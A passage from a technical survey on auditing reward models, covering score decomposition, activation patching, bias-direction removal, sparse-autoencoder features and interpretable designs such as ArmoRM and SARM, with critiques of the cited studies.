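A counterfactual test can only measure an attribute that someone or something has proposed. A fixed list may include length and confidence but omit what the reward model responds to. OpenAI could compare outputs with and without goblins because it already knew about its models' habit of mentioning them. Before that, an auditor would have had little reason to test for goblins.

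*RewardExplainer* has no fixed list, but it can propose only differences that a language model notices between the two responses it is given. Its filter also removes anything that both responses share. If no response in the sample mentions a goblin, or if all of them do, the method can't find a preference about goblins, however well the edits work. *UNMASK* can detect only patterns that can be written as code, so it misses shortcuts based on meaning or on a general style of writing, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge.

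Exhaustive token search found "sonder" because it needs no hypothesis, but it covers only very short answers. An auditor can combine the methods by using the search to suggest attributes and then testing them in full responses. To estimate what is still missing, the auditor could also check how much of the variation in score gaps the known attributes explain on new responses. If they leave much of it unexplained, that would mean the list is incomplete or the attributes interact. Explaining most of it would suggest that the list covers typical responses well, but the reward model could still have a strong preference for something that rarely appears in the sample.

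## Measurements inside reward models

Behavioural tests can show that a reward model penalises flattery, but not how the network computes the penalty. An auditor with access to the weights can investigate this by examining the network's activations. Scalar reward models are the easiest to study this way because the score comes from one weight vector and one hidden state.

### A score as a sum of contributions

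A reward head with weights $w$ and offset $b$ computes

$$r(x,y) = w\cdot h(x,y) + b,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the last token of the response. The dot product $w\cdot h$ multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results.

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, the hidden state is itself a sum. Each token starts as an embedding vector, and every layer adds two more vectors to it. One comes from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. If $c_0$ is the last token's embedding and $c_1,\dots,c_K$ are the vectors that the blocks add, then

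$$h = \sum_{k=0}^{K} c_k \qquad\text{and so}\qquad r = b + \sum_{k=0}^{K} w\cdot c_k.$$

Each term is one block's contribution to the score. Most models rescale the sum before it reaches the reward head. Llama models, for example, divide it by its root-mean-square size and multiply each coordinate by a fixed gain. The gain can be folded into $w$, and the division scales every term equally, so the terms still add up exactly to the score for any one response. But the divisor differs between responses, so a block that adds the same vector to two responses can still contribute to the gap in their scores.

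In the egg example, answer A scored 1.3 and the flattering answer B scored 0.5. Suppose the network has a single layer and two-dimensional hidden states, with $w = (1, 0.5)$, no offset and no rescaling.

| Source | Vector for A | Contribution to A | Vector for B | Contribution to B | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.3 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Attention | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.2) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
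| MLP | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.7 | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0 | 0.7 |
| Total | (0.8, 1.0) | 1.3 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The MLP accounts for most of the gap, but the table doesn't reveal what it responded to. A sparse autoencoder, applied here to the hidden state instead of a text embedding, offers a second way to divide the score. It multiplies each dictionary direction $d_i$ by an activation $f_i$, which is zero for most features on any given input. With a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ and a leftover error $e$,

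$$h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + e \qquad\text{gives}\qquad r = b + w\cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + w\cdot e.$$

One unit of feature $i$ adds $w\cdot d_i$ to the score. This amount depends only on the weights, so an auditor can sort all the features in the dictionary by it before scoring any responses.

Suppose the autoencoder finds a direction for directness, $(0.6, 0.8)$, and one for flattery, $(0, -1)$, with $w\cdot d_i$ values of 1.0 and −0.5. If directness has an activation of 1.2 in A and 0.7 in B, and flattery has 0 in A and 0.4 in B, then directness contributes 0.5 to the gap and flattery 0.2. The error accounts for the remaining 0.1. Autoencoders learn to keep the overall error small, but $w\cdot e$ can still be large, so an auditor should check how well the features reproduce the actual scores. The formula holds only for an autoencoder that reads the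 final hidden state, because a feature from an earlier layer can also affect the score through every later block.

Nadaf (2026) implemented both sums in *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing reward models, but had run only the first. The test covered two eight-billion-parameter models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, whose head rates several qualities separately. It used 200 RewardBench pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of the 200 pairs for each quality. Nadaf also multiplied $w$ by the running total after each layer. In Skywork, the gap between the two responses reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it did so at 64% to 78%, depending on the quality tested, and the point varied more between pairs.

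### Contribution and causal effect

The sum doesn't show that Skywork forms its preferences in its last few layers, because it assigns each vector along $w$ to the block that adds it, even if that block only passes on what an earlier one detected.

Suppose an early attention block detects flattery and adds a vector at right angles to $w$, so its contribution to the score is zero. A later MLP reads this vector and adds another that lowers the score by 0.5. The sum attributes the entire penalty to the MLP, yet disabling the attention block would remove the penalty. Conversely, disabling a block with a large contribution may barely change the score, because a later block would compensate.

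*Activation patching* directly measures a block's effect on the score. The auditor runs the model on the rejected response and saves one block's output, then runs the model on the preferred response, replacing that block's output with the saved one and letting the later blocks recompute. If the score falls sharply, the preferred response's high score depended on the block. Patching from the preferred response into the rejected one tests whether the block can raise the score by itself.

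Nadaf patched all 64 blocks of both models on one pair each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, then compared the blocks' ranking by contribution with their ranking by the effect of patching them. The rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relationship) averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, where the correlation was −0.445, the last MLP had the largest contribution (5.60), but the first MLP had the largest effect (30.31) and the late MLPs had almost none.

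Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, because other paths can compensate for a missing late block, while nothing downstream can replace the early ones. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the rescaling and the reward head come after it. Its contribution and its effect should nearly agree if both concern the last token. They may differ because the library swaps activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter text, whereas the contributions are measured only at the last token. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its own activations, so swapping the last MLP's output at earlier positions can't change the score.

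The largest effects are also hard to interpret. Once the two responses diverge, the swap gives each word an output that the block computed for a different word. An effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness pairs. The patched network was probably in a state that neither response would produce.

This single-author preprint therefore supports the general warning better than the particular numbers, which come from three pairs per model. A cleaner test would use many pairs of equal length that differ in only a few words, such as an answer with "Great question" and the same answer with a neutral opening. Computing time is a practical obstacle, since patching every block for one pair took about 30 minutes on a single A100 processor, compared with ten seconds for the contributions.

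### Removing a direction from the hidden state

An auditor who suspects a particular bias can skip the individual blocks and look for the bias in the final hidden state. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, built pairs of inputs that differ in one property, such as verbosity, and subtracted the average hidden state of one group from that of the other:

$$p = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}\rVert}.$$

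This is a difference-of-means probe, a direction of length one that points from concise answers towards verbose ones. They then removed the part of each hidden state that lies along it, with a strength $\alpha$ that was usually 1:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

When a linear reward head reads $h'$, the new score is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p).$$

Removing the direction is thus the same as replacing the head's weights with $w - \alpha(w\cdot p)p$. A reward model can represent a property without using it to score answers. A probe may separate verbose answers from concise ones perfectly, but if $w\cdot p$ is zero, removing the probe's direction leaves every score unchanged.

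A direction may also not represent the concept it is named after. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts and added them to Skywork's hidden activations. Adding "confidence" raised the score by 0.77 per unit and "hedging" raised it by 0.71, although the two should be opposites. Perhaps both directions captured something else that their examples shared. Testing a probe on new examples, and on examples of the opposite property, can reveal this problem.

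Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Four were near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa.

To test for length bias, the researchers used school mathematics problems. Each had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a verbose version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A model without a length bias would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer was verbose. To test the effect of expressed uncertainty, they prefixed an answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and measured how much less often the model chose a correct answer with this prefix.

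| Reward model | Accuracy, concise | Accuracy, verbose | Verbose, after removal | Loss from hedging, in points | Loss after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

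DeBERTa favoured long answers so strongly that it looked accurate on the verbose versions, but removing the length direction reduced its accuracy to about chance. The four newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and often chose a short wrong answer over a long right one. Removing the direction substantially improved three of them but made no significant difference to Skywork-Llama-8B.

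Hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models, and removing one direction almost eliminated the loss. Before the removal, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred direct wording to hedged wording on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, 98.8% of the time when it ranked the answers correctly and 87.2% of the time when it didn't. Afterwards, the figures were 74.3% and 23.1%. The preference for confident wording had been masking information about whether the model was likely to be right.

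A third bias depends on where the correct answer appears in a list of options within the prompt, not on the order of two responses in a pairwise model. DeBERTa's accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics varied with the answer's position by a standard deviation of 27.7 points before the bias was removed and 4.3 after. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the standard deviation was 7.6 before and 7.7 after. Fein and colleagues nevertheless group position with length and uncertainty as biases that a linear fix can handle.

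### Biases that a linear fix does not separate

Sycophancy was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise judge correctly, the model favoured agreement in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an "agreement" direction often reduced this, but usually reduced helpful agreement too. On the BigBench questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured agreement with wrong suggestions 36.5% of the time before the removal and 16.0% after. But when the model had the wrong answer and the user suggested the right one, it favoured agreement 57.0% of the time before the removal and only 16.8% after.

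In the egg example, removing the flattery direction, $(0,-1)$, changes the reward head from $(1, 0.5)$ to $(1, 0)$. The scores become 0.8 and 0.4, so the gap between them shrinks by 0.4, although flattery had contributed only 0.2 to it. The other 0.2 came from directness, whose direction overlaps with that of flattery. If a model represents agreeing with a right answer and agreeing with a wrong one in nearly the same direction, adjusting the reward head along that direction cannot discard one and keep the other.

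Fein and colleagues also checked this by training a linear classifier on the hidden states to distinguish the two kinds of agreement. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77 for sycophancy and between 0.84 and 1.00 for length. After they removed the length classifier's direction and trained a new classifier, the AUC for length dropped to between 0.51 and 0.77. One direction had carried most of the information about length, though not all of it in the smallest Skywork model.

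They also class sensitivity to the style of particular language models as resistant to a linear fix. To measure it, they took the probability that each of ten language models assigned to a response, compared it with the median of the other nine, and correlated the result with the reward. The average correlation was weak, about 0.1 in absolute value. But all five reward models gave higher scores to responses that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rated as relatively probable, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. Rewarding resemblance to a model's typical output need not be a flaw, since some models may write better responses. The evidence for resistance to a linear fix is also weaker for style than for sycophancy. In four of the five reward models, removing one direction lowered the AUC for style to about 0.54, much as it did for the biases classed as simple.

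The removals reduced performance elsewhere only slightly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with all the corrections combined. Fein and colleagues describe this as no worse than the original within a margin of five points. That margin is generous, about as wide as the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

They also used each reward model to select the best of 64 responses to a prompt (best-of-n sampling). With a new length direction built from similar prompts, the average correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. After correction for length, a judge preferred the responses selected with the modified model to those selected with the original for four of the five models. On mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, with almost all of the gain coming from DeBERTa.

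### Features from sparse autoencoders

Fein and colleagues had to choose in advance which biases to study, but a sparse autoencoder makes this unnecessary. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two small reward models, with one and three billion parameters, on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from three-quarters of the way through the network.

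To find the features relevant to safety, they added up each feature's activation over all the preferred responses ($h^+_i$) and all the rejected ones ($h^-_i$), and computed

$$s_i = \frac{h^+_i - h^-_i}{h^+_i + h^-_i + C},$$

where the constant $C$ prevents rarely active features from receiving extreme values. GPT-4o read examples of the features with the largest differences and rated their relevance to safety from one to five. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features with the top rating. One responds to refusals of illegal requests, for example, and another to discussions of personal data. In a check on 500 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

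A large $s_i$ means that a feature distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones, but the reward may not depend on that feature, because later layers may not use it. A feature's description can also identify the right topic but mislead about the direction of the preference. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that promotes harmful or discriminatory themes, but its positive $s_i$ means that it was more active in the preferred responses. The feature may respond to any text that mentions such themes, including refusals.

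Shi and colleagues ran two kinds of causal test. In the first, they used the 32 features to rank the training pairs, then trained new reward models on altered data. When they reversed the labels of a few pairs in which the features most strongly favoured the preferred response, performance on safety fell far more than when they reversed random pairs, and performance on general chat changed little. Removing the pairs at the other end of the ranking improved safety slightly. These results show that the features can be used to find influential training data, but not that the original reward model used them to compute its scores.

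The second test, which the paper calls preliminary, changed the reward model's computation by multiplying the activation of one feature, associated with refusing harmful requests, by five while the model scored each response. The scores of preferred responses rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. The rise in the safety pairs is direct evidence that this feature can affect the reward. The chat result is less informative because multiplying the feature would have had no effect if it was inactive in chat. Adding a fixed amount to the feature's activation in chat responses would test whether it affects their scores too, and amplifying an unrelated feature would show whether the increase is specific to the safety feature.

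### Features that track the form of an answer

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) use their own method to show that separating good responses from bad ones is a weak standard for a feature. They trained an autoencoder on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, rather than from a reward model, as it processed solutions that language models had written during reinforcement learning. They selected 1,000 solutions with high rewards and 1,000 with low ones.

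They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when points lie much nearer to their own group than to the other and close to 0 when the groups overlap. The score was 0.005 for all 16,384 features, and 0.79 after they kept only the features that distinguished the groups and plotted those in two dimensions. Because they had selected the features for the same separation they then measured, the higher score doesn't show that the autoencoder had discovered features of good reasoning.

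The two groups also differed in form. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. The median length was 1,211 words for high-reward solutions and 453 for low-reward ones. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer reached an AUC of 0.70. One based on word and phrase counts reached 0.75 on held-out solutions. An autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary text yielded no feature that separated the groups. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete. Their results come from single runs, and they didn't test how much sorting the solutions by reward matters by training an autoencoder on unsorted ones.

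The same problem could affect the features in *SAFER*. Ravuru and Srivastava found that apologetic refusals predict the label almost perfectly in the safety part of RewardBench 2. A feature described as refusing illegal requests might therefore respond to the apology. An auditor could check this by scoring refusals without an apology and apologies followed by a harmful answer.

### A warning from saliency maps

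Even a correct account of what changes the reward may not be enough to predict what a policy will do. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) encountered this problem in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, one of the first attempts to interpret learned rewards. They used saliency maps, which show how much the reward would change if each part of the input changed slightly.

In one experiment, an agent moved through an 11-by-11 grid and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. The reward network received an image from before each move and one from after it. Computing the reward correctly requires both, because the agent hides the goal square when standing on it. But a saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible, and tested this with artificial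 images. The network gave a reward near 1 when the goal was removed, and near 0 when there were two goals, even if the agent had reached one of them.

The network had learned the wrong rule, and in a version of the grid with two goals its outputs were far from the true rewards. Yet policies trained on those outputs did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal still earned about 0 and every other position earned slightly less, so the agent had the same reason to go to a goal. The learned reward would have failed badly if the grid had contained an object that removed all the goals, because it would have sent the agent to that object.

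For language models, a saliency map of a single score may highlight words in the prompt that affect only the constant $c(x)$, which is the same for every response to that prompt and so doesn't influence the policy. Mapping the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt avoids this problem, because the constant cancels.

### Applying the tools to a pairwise-input model

Nadaf, Fein and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues all studied models that score one response at a time. Much of the mathematics carries over to a model that reads two. If its last layer is linear, the log-odds of preferring the first response are

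$$\ell(A,B) = w\cdot h(A,B) + b,$$

and they split exactly into contributions from the blocks. The same works for a language model that answers with a letter, with the difference between the output vectors for the two letters in the place of $w$.

The contributions, however, belong to the pair. In a scalar model, the auditor can attribute one part of the gap to A's hidden state and the rest to B's. A joint reader has only one hidden state, and an attention block that processes the second response may already be comparing it with the first. To see whether flattery has a consistent price, an auditor can remove it from B and compare the effect against two different opponents:

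$$\big[\ell(B',A) - \ell(B,A)\big] - \big[\ell(B',C) - \ell(B,C)\big],$$

where $B'$ is B without the flattery. If the comparison rests on a score for each response, the result is zero. If removing the flattery adds 0.5 against A but only 0.1 against C, the result is 0.4, and no single number describes what flattery costs. Because $\ell$ is a sum over blocks, the auditor can compute this quantity for each block and see which ones make the price depend on the opponent.

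The same method can trace order effects. A model without them satisfies $\ell(A,B) = -\ell(B,A)$, so the two log-odds average zero. In the earlier example, A's probability was 0.8 in first place and 0.6 in second. The log-odds for the first position are therefore 1.39 and −0.41, and their average, 0.49, is the advantage of coming first. Splitting that average by block shows where the advantage enters the final sum. Patching one block's activations from one order into the other would test which blocks cause it, but the two responses would have to be the same length for their positions to match.

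### Directions for a vector model

The General Preference Model gives each response a vector, so its head has several weight vectors in place of one. In the case with two coordinates, suppose that they are $a_i = w_a\cdot h_i$ and $b_i = w_b\cdot h_i$. The log-odds of response $i$ against response $j$ become

$$a_i b_j - b_i a_j = (b_j\, w_a - a_j\, w_b)\cdot h_i.$$

For any fixed opponent, the expression in brackets is a single direction, so all the tools for scalar heads apply to it, but the direction changes with the opponent. In the earlier example, A's vector is $(2, 0.25)$, B's is $(0, 1)$ and C's is $(-2, 0.25)$. The direction that scores A is $w_a$ against B and $0.25\,w_a + 2\,w_b$ against C. A feature that affects only A's second coordinate therefore has no effect on its score against B but a large effect on its score against C.

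An auditor can average the coordinates of responses from a known policy to get one direction for a typical opponent. Zhang and colleagues' version fixes the vector length, which also rescales the result for every response, much as the final rescaling does in a scalar model. Its weights depend on the prompt, so the auditor has to recompute the direction for each prompt.

### The implicit reward, token by token

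The implicit reward divides most naturally along the text. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before it, so the logarithm is a sum:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. This split is exact and takes no more computation than the reward itself. A scalar reward model's output does not split this way, because its head reads only the last token's hidden state, where the network has already combined the whole response.

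Answer B in the egg example had an implicit reward of −0.5. Suppose the tokens of the opening praise contribute −0.35, the cooking time +0.05 and the history of egg timers −0.20. The auditor can see that most of the negative reward comes from the praise, but not whether training penalised praise itself. Praise may usually have come before long, rambling responses in the training data, and the policy may have learned to avoid an opening that leads to them.

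The auditor can't settle the matter by editing the response, because each token's value depends only on the text before it. Cutting the history of egg timers that follows the praise leaves the praise's values unchanged. The auditor would have to change the training data, for instance by adding comparisons in which short answers open with praise, and then retrain the policy. The values also depend on the exact wording, as Razin and colleagues' experiments with paraphrases showed, so a low value for "Great question" may not extend to other compliments.

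Tracing a token's value back to the network is possible but involves two models. The log-probability of a token is its raw output, called a logit, minus a term that depends on the logits of every other token, and that term doesn't split neatly by block. It cancels if the auditor compares two candidates for the same position, such as "Great" and "Boil" as the first word. The difference in their implicit rewards is then

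$$\beta\,\Big[(u_1-u_2)\cdot h_\theta \;-\; (v_1-v_2)\cdot h_{\text{ref}}\Big],$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the trained policy's output vectors for the two words and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are those of the reference policy. Each dot product is a sum over blocks, and both models have the same blocks, so the auditor can subtract one sum from the other and see which contributions training changed. Whether those blocks cause the shift from "Great" to "Boil" is again a question for patching. Copying a block's output from the reference policy into the trained one would show how much of the old preference returns.

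## Reward models built to explain their scores

Breaking a score into components after training is slow, and the components may have no clear meaning. Some developers therefore build the reward model from named components, or train it to write reasons before it gives a verdict. Both methods make a score easier to interpret, but a component named "safety" may respond to something else, and the written reasons may not have affected the verdict.

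### Nineteen named ratings and a gate

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a scalar reward model that rates each response on 19 qualities and combines the ratings into one score. The training ratings come from eight datasets. HelpSteer, for example, supplies human ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, while UltraFeedback supplies GPT-4's ratings for qualities such as honesty. Where two datasets covered similar qualities, the researchers kept the qualities separate because the judges had followed different instructions, so ArmoRM has two outputs for helpfulness.

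Wang, Xiong and colleagues took an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with eight billion parameters, froze it, and fitted 19 linear outputs to its final hidden state. The network had already learned its preferences by then, so the outputs' names describe what one can read from it, not how it learned or computed those preferences.

A second network, the gate, reads the prompt and returns 19 weights that are never negative and add up to one. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained it on ten preference datasets with the Bradley–Terry loss. If $g_i(x)$ is the weight for quality $i$ and $r'_i$ is the rating after a correction for length, the final score is

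$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y).$$

The gate takes only the prompt as input, so all responses to a prompt get the same weights. The difference between two responses' scores is therefore exactly the sum of one term per quality, $g_i(x)\,[r'_i(x,y_1) - r'_i(x,y_2)]$.

Suppose there are only two qualities, and a user asks how to open a locked car without the key. One response declines and suggests a locksmith, and the other gives instructions.

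| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Score with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Gives instructions | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

The gate might output the first pair of weights if the user mentions having locked the keys inside, and the second if the user mentions a neighbour's car. In practice the ratings would change with the prompt too, but even with fixed ratings, declining scores higher whenever the weight on safety is above 0.54.

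An auditor can read the weights for any prompt, but the gate that produces them is a network with three hidden layers, and nothing explains why it produces those weights. The auditor would have to try many prompts and watch how the weights change. The gate also complicates internal measurements. Nadaf points out that no single direction in the hidden state gives ArmoRM's reward, so *reward-lens* uses the plain average of the 19 directions in its overall analyses. Those analyses therefore describe the model under equal weights, which the gate may never produce.

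The correction for length changes what a rating means. Most of the 19 ratings rose with verbosity, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}.$$

The correction subtracts $\lambda_i$ times the verbosity score from each rating, with $\lambda_i$ chosen so that the corrected rating has no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. If helpfulness is 0.8, verbosity is 0.6 and $\lambda_i$ is 0.5, the corrected helpfulness is 0.5, although annotators would have given about 0.8. The corrected rating could still correlate with verbosity on prompts unlike those in UltraFeedback.

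ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built from. It did slightly worse on easy chat prompts (96.9 against 99.4) and much better on hard ones (76.8 against 65.1). Splitting the score into named parts evidently did not reduce overall accuracy, though the additional training data may explain the gain.

### Does the safety output measure safety?

ArmoRM's only safety output was trained on BeaverTails-30k, which labels each response as safe or unsafe. The output's name is accurate in that it predicts this label. Whether it measures safety more generally depends on how annotators applied the label and which properties of the text the linear fit uses.

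Wang, Xiong and colleagues evaluated only ArmoRM's final score, which was 92.2% accurate on RewardBench's safety prompts. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared eight open reward models on the safety part of the harder RewardBench 2. ArmoRM had the lowest accuracy, at 82.2%. An ordinary scalar model from Skywork, which has no output labelled safety, reached 94.2%. These figures do not show whether ArmoRM's safety output was inaccurate or the gate gave it too little weight.

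To test the output itself, an auditor would check its ratings against other annotators' labels for the same responses. The test set should separate apologies from refusals, as with the *SAFER* features, and include helpful answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Overlap between the outputs also makes them harder to interpret. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) combines an output for overall preference with outputs for separate attributes on one shared network. Its theory assumes that attribute scores, taken together, rise with overall preference, because better responses tend to be better in several ways. This assumption is plausible, but attributes that rise together have less informative names. If helpfulness and correctness nearly always rise together, the gate could move weight from one to the other with little effect on the scores.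 An auditor would need responses that are correct but unhelpful, or helpful but incorrect, to find out which attribute matters.

### Testing for six qualities in the hidden state

An output named after a quality can measure it only if the network represents that quality. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) test whether reward models do this, using a benchmark called MRMBench. They freeze a reward model and train a linear classifier on its final hidden state to predict how annotators graded a response. The benchmark has six such tasks, one each for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An easy version has two classes per quality, such as harmful and harmless, and a hard version adds a class in between.

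A General Preference Model with eight billion parameters, which represents each response as a vector, had the highest average of the 16 models they list. It scored 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. A reward model the researchers trained from the same Llama model scored 75.2% and 62.0%. The General Preference Model was also the best on harmlessness, at 90.9%, but several smaller models beat it on coherence. No model ranked high on all six qualities. Wang, Huo and colleagues suggest that preference data may focus on some qualities and neglect others, or that current training methods may balance them poorly.

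Part of this unevenness may come from the test. On the easy version, five of the 16 models scored 90.9% on complexity, and another four were within 0.2 points. This could happen if about 91% of the test responses had the same label and the classifiers nearly always predicted it. Two models tied for the best correctness score on the easy version, at 74.5%. On the hard version they scored 28.2% and 27.2%, below the 33% expected from guessing evenly among three classes. A high rank on one quality is therefore weak evidence that the model represents it well.

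A classifier also can't show whether the reward depends on the quality it finds. Wang, Huo and colleagues try to measure this with *inference-time probing*. For each quality, they cluster the hidden states of example responses and find each cluster's centre. They then measure how far a new response's hidden state is from these centres, and take a short distance as a sign that the reward relies on that quality. For instance, a response to "How to make a pipe bomb?" was close to the harmlessness centres.

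However, a hidden state's distance from a cluster does not show that the reward relies on that distance. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the reward head was $(1, 0.5)$ and the hidden state $(0.8, 1.0)$ scored 1.3. The state $(-0.2, 3.0)$ is 2.2 units away and also scores 1.3. One state could lie at the centre of the harmless cluster and the other far outside it, and both would still receive the same reward.

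The distances may be more useful as a measure of confidence. Wang, Huo and colleagues trained a policy with PPO and skipped any response that was too far from every centre. The policy's win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, was 62.5%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of responses at random. This could be because the reward model was more reliable on familiar kinds of response, whichever qualities it relied on.

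Across ten reward models, accuracy on each MRMBench task correlated with the win rate of the policy trained with that model, with coefficients above 0.8. The reward models came from two base models and five amounts of training data, so more data or a stronger base model may have improved both accuracy and win rate.

### A score made from sparse features

Researchers have to choose in advance which qualities annotators will grade. Zhang, Shi and colleagues avoid this with SARM, a reward model that computes its score from the features of a built-in sparse autoencoder.

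They first trained the autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model as it processed about a billion tokens of web text. They used only the last token of each sentence, hoping to obtain features that reflect whole sentences instead of single words. They then discarded the upper half of the language model and connected a linear reward head to the features. If $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, the score is

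$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

In this second stage, they trained the head and the lower half of the network on about 80,000 comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. The version built on an eight-billion-parameter model has a dictionary of about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. These features are the head's only input, so they account for the entire score. By contrast, when an auditor fits an autoencoder to a finished reward model, the error term can account for some of the score.

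The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, above GPT-4.1 (72.3) and Skywork's scalar model (71.8). When Zhang, Shi and colleagues replaced the pretrained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. Pretraining the autoencoder on every token instead of sentence endings gave 71.5. The pretrained features clearly helped this architecture, but it is less certain how SARM compares with a conventional reward head, because these experiments do not include one trained on the same half-network.

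The meaning of the features is harder to establish. The encoder stayed fixed in the second stage of training but the layers below it changed, so the text that activated a feature could also change. Zhang, Shi and colleagues therefore interpreted the features after that stage. GPT-4o read passages that activated a feature, described what they had in common and rated their consistency from one to five.

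Some of the published descriptions fit their passages only loosely. One feature with a positive weight is labelled "ethical considerations", but its passages include an offer to answer further questions. A feature with a negative weight, labelled "derogatory and offensive", responds to advice about living frugally and using aliases. The same sentence about reusable code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some features may have unclear meanings. A stricter check would have another model or a person use each description to predict which new passages activate the feature.

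They also tested whether changing a feature's weight had the intended effect. They chose the feature most associated with preferred responses to safety prompts and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of preferred safety responses in RewardBench 2 rose, while the scores of all other responses, taken together, barely changed. This shows that the feature is selective, but a feature that responds to apologetic refusals could produce the same result. The comparison group also combined rejected safety responses with all responses on other subjects, which could hide a change in the scores of the rejected safety responses.

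### Reasons written before the verdict

A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgement in words. It can work in what Wu calls pointwise or pairwise mode. In pointwise mode, it might read the egg question with answer A, write that A gives the time clearly in one sentence, and then grade it 4 out of 5. In pairwise mode, it might read both answers, write that B adds praise and history to the same information, and choose A.

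When a judge model writes its reasons before its verdict, the probability of the verdict is less informative than a pairwise-input model's output. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that the choice is already made in the written reasoning and the final word only repeats it. The probability can therefore be near one even when the decision was close. An auditor could estimate how close it was by having the judge write many judgements of the same pair and counting the verdicts.

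### Correct verdicts with poor reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons given by language models acting as judges with those of human experts. They used GPT-5 to split the experts' explanations into separate points, asked 19 judges for five reasons each, and had another model match those reasons to the experts' points. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of the experts' points that a judge also made.

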